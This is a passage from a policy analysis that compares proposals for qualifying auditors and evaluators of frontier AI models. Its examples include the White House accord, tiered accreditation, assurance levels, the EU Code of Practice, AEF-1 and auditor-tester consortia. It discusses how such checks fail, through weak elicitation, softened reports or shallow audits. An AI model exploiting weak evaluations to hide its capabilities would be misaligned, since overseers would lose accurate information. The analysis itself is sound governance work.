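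Professional buyers may be better than the public at reading scopes. An insurer that expects to lose money on a bad evaluation has good reason to hire someone who understands accreditation, and a large client can refuse to sign until it gets the documents. But even expert buyers can fail to ask the right question. Some of the Ontario institutions affected by the PowerSchool breach had negotiated customised agreements, and some had hired outside experts to review the terms or assess the risks. But Ontario IPC found that the agreements did not appear to require PowerSchool's own staff to use multi-factor authentication on the portal.

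People are also less likely to read a certificate carefully when others would bear most of the harm. A developer that commissions an evaluation may be satisfied with a certificate because other people would suffer most of the damage if somebody used its model in an attack, and those people are unlikely ever to see the certificate's scope. The argument from professional buyers therefore applies best to insurers with large sums at stake and regulators with enough technical staff to question what they receive.

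Some assurance may also be better than none. Ontario IPC notes that evidence of ISO/IEC 27001 certification and SOC 2 reports can play an important role in overseeing an organisation and its vendors, and it continued to recommend audit clauses after the breach. If a buyer would otherwise check nothing, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with a relevant scope gives it some evidence about record-keeping and oversight. The argument fails if the certificate leads the buyer to cancel a more informative check or to replace healthy doubt with unearned confidence in the evaluator. A buyer can guard against both by deciding, before it looks at any certificates, what evidence of testing skill it needs.

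Management audits can also find problems that technical testers miss. Suppose an evaluator earns 60% of its revenue from one developer and lets that developer's staff edit reports before publication. A specialist who repeated the evaluator's tests might get the same scores and never learn about the edits. An auditor who compared drafts with final reports and interviewed the testers could discover that the evaluator had softened its conclusions.

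This is the best argument for requiring a management audit alongside technical checks, but the audit would have to cover the evaluator's dealings with clients. The evaluator's procedures would need to treat outside influence as a risk, so that the auditor could check those dealings against them. The relying party would also have to learn the result. Under the current rules, an auditor could record the edits as a minor failing, accept the evaluator's plan to stop them, and recommend certification. The insurer would then see a valid certificate but could not tell which earlier reports the developer had edited.

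## Proposals for deciding who is qualified to evaluate frontier models

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's name for AI. The accord commits the companies to an outside assessment of their safety controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is two pages long and creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies must now choose assessors with little guidance from the accord.

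### What the accord asks of an auditor

The accord sets out four layers of checks. Each company sets up controls to monitor what its models can do in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside assessor checks them independently, and a board committee receives the reports.

The accord's clause on outside assessment requires each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The assessor must check whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The accord's only condition for the assessor is independence, which it does not define, and none of its four layers sets requirements for the assessor's training, experience, accreditation or record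 of testing models.

A company could therefore hire a firm that has audited management systems for decades or one that builds cyber ranges. The better choice depends on what "operating as intended" means. If a developer intended to run a set of cyber tests before every release, an auditor can confirm from the records that it did. But judging whether the tests were good enough to show what the model can do requires someone who understands elicitation. The wording allows both readings, and the one that requires only records would cost a company much less to satisfy.

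The signatories agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have a board committee review its compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

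Each company will hire its auditor up to a month before it has minimum standards for the controls the auditor will check. The auditor could comment on the drafts, but it would then be assessing standards it had helped to write.

A company that must hire somebody within weeks will probably look for a credential that already exists. Certification firms can show an accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, but no evaluator is known to have one for dangerous capability tests. The December statement also mentions only an "external auditor", whereas the accord referred to an "auditor or evaluator". This is probably shorthand, but it could make companies even more likely to choose auditing firms.

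Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration has announced no way of enforcing the commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so they could decide among themselves what qualifications auditors need. That might be the fastest route, but the companies under audit would be deciding who may audit them.

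State legislators face the same gap. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, describes an Illinois statute that requires an audit by a profession that does not exist. Transparency Coalition, in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms, verifying safety protocols and compliance with the law. An auditor could do this well without being able to judge whether a developer's capability tests were any good.

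### Two certification firms ask for rules

Desai objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, transparent methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality oversight, with accreditation "where appropriate".

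Desai's firm, Schellman, would gain from rules like these. It already sells accredited AI assurance and has certified Anthropic and AWS, so an accreditation requirement would favour it over a small research group that has never applied for accreditation. But Desai concedes, against this interest, that technical evaluators understand model behaviour and attack scenarios, that assurance professionals know how to evaluate governance and evidence, and that "neither automatically qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system". If she is right, Schellman's accreditation to certify management systems is not enough to qualify it to test a model, nor is METR's skill at testing enough to qualify it to audit a board.

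Desai does not explain how to tell whether a technical evaluator is competent. Her "independent quality review" could be a strong check or a weak one, depending on what the reviewer does. Birch, the hypothetical evaluator, spent 40 hours rewording its prompts when the model needed somewhere to store notes. A reviewer who only read Birch's file would have passed it, but one who ran the model again with other tools would have caught the mistake.

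Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another firm that sells audits and certification, also wants rules for accord auditors. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), he argues, partly on commercial grounds, that a credible audit market protects the public and also protects auditors who work properly from being undercut by those who don't.

Undercutting is a risk among testers too. An evaluator that spends 40 working days on a test has to charge about four times as much as one that spends 10. If the developer cannot see the difference in quality, or prefers the low score that a hurried test tends to produce, the careful evaluator loses the contract. A minimum requirement prevents undercutting only on what it covers. If it sets years of experience and hours of training, as ISO/IEC 42006 does, firms will meet it and then compete by cutting the time they spend on elicitation.

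### Accreditation by speciality

The most developed alternative comes from Brundage and colleagues, who want the field to set up a tiered Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program with "specialty endorsements". A firm with a general accreditation and an endorsement for cyberattacks, for example, would need another endorsement before it could offer tests in biology. This suits capability testing much better than a single credential for "AI assurance" would.

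An endorsement's value would depend on how a firm earns it. Suppose the cyber endorsement requires two employees with three years of security experience. Alder, which found out what the model could do, and Birch, which did not, would probably both qualify. If each applicant instead had two weeks to find a hidden ability in a model, Alder would be much more likely to pass. The proposal is compatible with either requirement, but checking experience is far easier to administer, so there is a real danger that the programme would start with CVs and never introduce the practical test.

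New firms might also be unable to get endorsed. If an endorsement requires a record of frontier evaluations, a new firm needs access to frontier models to earn it, but developers might give access only to endorsed firms. The programme could avoid this by examining applicants on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These are somewhat less capable than the best closed models, but they are good enough to test whether an applicant can find out what a particular model can do.

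The main objection is that a small field would be accrediting itself. The proposal's co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which evaluate models, and from UL Solutions, a testing and certification company. They know what the work involves, which is a reason to listen to them, but their employers could also end up writing entry requirements for their own competitors. (Not every co-author endorses every claim in the paper.)

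### Grading the audit as well as the auditor

A skilled firm can still do a superficial audit, for example because the developer gives it four days and no access to internal data. Brundage and colleagues address this with AI Assurance Levels, which grade the audit rather than the firm.

| Level | What it involves | When the proposal expects it |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavier reliance on what the company provides; conclusions mainly about a particular system | Now, as a baseline for frontier AI; equal to the best current practice |
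| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a view of risks across the whole company | Soon, for the companies closest to the state of the art |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels would make the accord's assessments much easier for readers to compare. If two developers both announced that an independent auditor had found their controls to be working, a reader who saw "AAL-1" on one report and "AAL-2" on the other would know that the second auditor had taken less on trust.

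But the levels mostly measure access and depth rather than skill. Even with complete access to a developer's models, records and staff, Birch could give a model the wrong tools, and a high level would make readers more likely to trust the mistaken result. A report should therefore show the level of the audit and evidence that the auditor can run its tests.

### An "auditor of auditors"

Accreditation usually happens before the work a client relies on. Brundage and colleagues also want a body that can act afterwards, modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies. This body would be a non-profit with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Brundage and colleagues hope it could innovate as quickly as the private sector.

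The PCAOB inspects accounting firms partly by reviewing a sample of their past audits. An equivalent body for frontier evaluators could select some of a firm's old reports and have specialists repeat the tests. This is one of the few proposals that could examine results directly, and it would be hard to satisfy with good paperwork alone.

How well inspection worked would depend on how many of an evaluator's reports the inspectors repeated. Suppose that an evaluator has written 30 reports and 6 of them seriously understate a model's capabilities. If inspectors choose 3 reports at random and always recognise a bad one, they have about a 50% chance of picking at least one of the six. With 8 reports, the chance rises to about 87%. But repeating eight long cyber evaluations would be expensive, and developers would have to make the old models available again. Inspectors could save some of the cost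 by choosing reports with suspiciously low scores.

The body would need legislation, or at least government backing, and would compete with evaluators and developers for the same few specialists. The proposal includes a smaller step that needs no law or new regulator, in which AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would fund independent studies of the quality of audits and auditors and publish the results. Buyers would learn more than they can now even from a yearly exercise in which five evaluators tested the same open-weight model. Some evaluators' ties to effective altruism have already drawn complaints, so the choice of funders might cause trouble, and a mixture of insurers and investors would probably be more widely trusted than philanthropists alone.

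*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers.

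An industry body modelled on FINRA and set up by the developers would test the models itself, so outsiders would have to judge one tester instead of many. It could afford a large staff, and the developers would find it hard to refuse access to an organisation they had set up. It would also see how many models performed on the same tasks. But a mistake in its methods would affect every developer's results at once, with no second evaluator to catch it. Its members would also have an interest in tests that their models pass. FINRA works under a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and an AI version would be much less credible without similar oversight.

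### Criteria that developers apply themselves

Other proposals let the developer choose the evaluator and describe what makes an evaluator good. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is the most specific. Companies can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter expects providers of the most advanced models to use "adequately qualified" independent external evaluators, in addition to testing the models themselves.

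Under the code, an external evaluator must have substantial expertise in the kind of risk it is testing, technical skill and experience in evaluating models, and suitable information security. It must also agree to protect confidential information. For evaluation teams in general, the code lists indications of expertise such as a doctorate or equivalent experience, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of applied work in a relevant field.

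These criteria are much more relevant to evaluating frontier models than the experience requirements in ISO/IEC 42006, and a team that had only audited management systems would not meet them. But they still describe a person's background. If Birch's testers had doctorates in computer security and ten years of experience, a developer that looked only at their CVs would have no reason to prefer Alder.

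The code also allows a provider to do without external evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after a proper search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The second exception is reasonable in a field with so few evaluators, but it gives a provider that wants to avoid testing a reason to interpret "adequately qualified" strictly. The provider makes the initial judgement, and the EU's AI Office can question it later.

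The Frontier Model Forum's advice to its members similarly asks for people who combine technical skill in AI with knowledge of the risk. It has less authority than the EU code because the forum is an association of developers and no regulator checks whether members follow it. It might still shape the accord, because several of the signatories belong to the forum. If they discuss auditors at their regular meetings, they may well start from criteria they have already written.

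The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of evaluators. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. These conditions matter however skilled the evaluator is, because a report is of limited use if the evaluator cannot publish an unwelcome result or sees only the public version of a model. Evaluators can also cite the standard when a developer offers worse terms, which a small organisation would find harder to resist alone.

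Meeting AEF-1 does not show that an evaluator is qualified, though. Alder and Birch could both have worked under contracts that met every condition in it. A relying party that knows an evaluation met the standard can be more confident that the developer did not control the result, but it still needs other evidence that the evaluator could have found the capability. If buyers treated the label "AEF-1 compliant" as a mark of technical quality, it could easily create the same kind of false assurance as a management-system certificate.

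### Certifying people

The UK government's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025) covers a wider group of firms, from those that audit hiring software for bias to those that test advanced models. It compares certifying professionals, certifying assurance processes and accrediting firms, and favours starting with professionals. The government planned to convene a consortium of interested organisations to develop a code of ethics and a skills framework as a basis for later certification or registration.

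Certifying people has an advantage over the other credentials because certificates stay with the testers who earned them. If a small evaluator's best testers leave, the firm keeps its accreditation until somebody reassesses it. A client could ask which certified testers would work on its evaluation and name them in the contract.

Examining candidates is the difficult part. A written exam can test whether they know what elicitation is, but hardly whether they would notice, 30 hours into a project, that the model keeps losing track of its network scans. A practical exam could test this, for instance by giving candidates a model with a weak set of tools and a week to improve its score. That would be expensive, and examiners would need new tasks every time because candidates would share the old ones.

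Capability testing also depends on teams and equipment. An excellent tester who joins a firm with a badly built cyber range may produce bad results for months. Since only a small share of AI assurance involves frontier models, a general qualification could mostly cover documentation, law and fairness testing. A frontier evaluator's clients would need to see a separate certificate for each kind of dangerous capability, much like the endorsements Brundage and colleagues want for firms.

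### Pairing a controls examination with repeated tests

Some proposals combine evidence about management with test results. Desai praises a joint offering from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, a company that helps insure AI agents and writes standards for them. The offering pairs SOC 2, in which accountants examine a company's controls, with certification to AIUC-1, a standard that includes quarterly technical testing of AI agents.

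Quarterly testing is a clear improvement on the audit schedule for a management-system certificate. A company would go through about twelve rounds of tests in the three years that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts, compared with three audits. If an update made an agent easier to manipulate, the next round might reveal it within three months. But frontier systems change so quickly that a major release should trigger a new test without waiting for the end of the quarter.

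The tests also serve a different purpose. A company that buys an AI agent for customer service wants to know whether somebody can trick it into revealing other customers' data. The tester attacks the agent as the company will use it, with its safeguards on. A firm could be very good at this without the computing budget or cyber range needed for a dangerous capability evaluation.

The pairing also does not remove the need to judge the tester. Desai writes that the assessors applying such methods must still demonstrate expertise, independence and accountability. Repeating a test does not help much if the method is weak. A tester who uses the wrong tools every quarter will report twelve reassuring results over three years instead of one, and a buyer might find the longer record more persuasive.

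The useful part of the offering for frontier models is its combination of a controls examination with repeated testing by specialists. The examination could show that a developer runs its capability tests before every release and acts on the results, and the specialists' testing could show whether those results are right. This would require a version of AIUC-1 written for dangerous capabilities, and the testers would have to demonstrate that they can test each capability competently.

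### Consortia of auditors and testers

One organisation could also certify the management system while another tests the model. For example, a developer might have a rule to delay a model's release if the model completes more than half of its runs on a cyber range. If the developer's own testers reported a success rate of 30%, it would release the model.

A management auditor finds that the company followed its rule and that the right executive approved the release. An outside testing firm runs the model with better tools and gets 70%. Together they can conclude that the control worked as written but failed at its purpose. The auditor alone would have reported a working control, and the testers alone would have reported a dangerous model but might not have known that the company's release decision depended on the lower score.

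The auditor can also catch problems that the testing firm would miss. If the testing firm had confirmed the 30%, the auditor might still have found that the executive approved the release two days before the test results arrived. The developer would then have made the right decision by luck, and would probably make a wrong one eventually.

Brundage and colleagues suggest both subcontracting and consortia for audits that need more expertise than one organisation has. The choice between them matters if a certification body takes part and the audit is meant to lead to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certification bodies to outsource any part of such an audit.

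The certification body therefore cannot subcontract to a testing company. It could still bring in an individual tester as a technical expert, but one adviser with a few days on site could not run a long capability evaluation.

A consortium of equals would face fewer restrictions. The developer could sign separate contracts with the certification body and the testing firm, and each would do all of its own work and issue its own statement. The certification body would not be outsourcing anything, because testing the model is not part of the certification audit. Its auditors could read the test report as they would any other document from the client. On this reading, the ban allows consortia as long as the certificate doesn't depend on the testing firm doing any of the auditing.

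The ban may not apply to many of the assessments under the accord, since the accord does not call for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A firm accredited to issue such certificates can also sell a governance review that does not lead to one. It could hire any number of subcontractors for that review, provided it did not present the result as a certification. But the work might then count as an internal audit or as consultancy, and either would restrict the firm's ability to certify the same developer afterwards.

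The partners would need the developer's permission to share what they learn, because a certification body owes its clients confidentiality. Without it, the auditor in the example could not tell the testers that the company's release rule depended on a particular score. The contracts should therefore specify which findings each partner may share with the other.

Joint publication is riskier because it can make tests that no accreditor has examined appear to be covered by the certifier's accreditation. A press release would do this if it announced that "a consortium including an accredited certification body" had found a model safe. A joint report could avoid the problem by stating which organisation reached each conclusion and what evidence there is of its competence.

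Each partner may also assume that the other is responsible for a check. The testers may think the auditor has confirmed which version of the model they received, while the auditor treats this as a technical matter for the testers. Making one organisation responsible for the whole assessment would reduce this risk. A government institute such as AISI might be a good choice for that role when the work involves secret material or deep access to a model. It has no commercial reason to please the developer, but it could not take on every assessment that six companies will need.

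A consortium makes each member responsible for the work it claims to be good at, so a buyer can ask the testing firm for evidence of testing skill instead of inferring it from the certifier's credentials. However, a consortium does not show that any of its members is competent. That evidence would have to come from one of the other proposals, such as a speciality endorsement that firms earn in a practical test.

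### The proposals compared

Several of these proposals are compatible, so a relying party could reasonably ask for more than one. The table lists what each would mainly examine if carried out as described.

| Proposal | What it would examine | Who would run it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer's controls; nothing about the assessor except independence | Each developer chooses its assessor | Any independent firm could qualify |
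| Minimum rules for assessors (Desai) | Qualifications, methods, conflicts of interest and quality review | Not specified | May favour existing assurance firms without testing their technical skill |
| Tiered accreditation with speciality endorsements (Brundage and colleagues) | Testing skill in each field, if endorsements require a practical test | The AI evaluation field | Evaluators would set the entry rules for their competitors |
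| AI Assurance Levels (Brundage and colleagues) | The depth of an audit and how much the auditor took on trust | Auditors, under a shared framework | Deep access does not make a tester skilled |
| "Auditor of auditors" (Brundage and colleagues) | Auditors' work, possibly by repeating past tests | A non-profit whose standards the government approves | Needs political backing and scarce specialists |
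| Industry standards body (Rubio-Licht) | Models, before release | A body set up by developers | Developers would influence the tests of their own models |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators' expertise, experience and security | Developers, with the AI Office able to question their choices | Relies on background, and has an exception when a search finds nobody |
| Frontier Model Forum's criteria | Technical skill and knowledge of the risk | Developers | Voluntary, and written by the industry under assessment |
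| AEF-1 | Independence, access and transparency | Evaluators and the developers they work with | Does not examine testing skill |
| UK roadmap | The skills and ethics of individual professionals | A professional body, yet to be established | A general examination may say little about frontier testing |
| AICPA and AIUC offering | A company's controls and, every quarter, its AI agents | Accountants and technical testers | Made for agents in use, not for dangerous capabilities |
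| Consortium | Management and test results, each by a specialist | An auditing firm and a testing firm, ideally with one in the lead | Each member still has to prove its competence |
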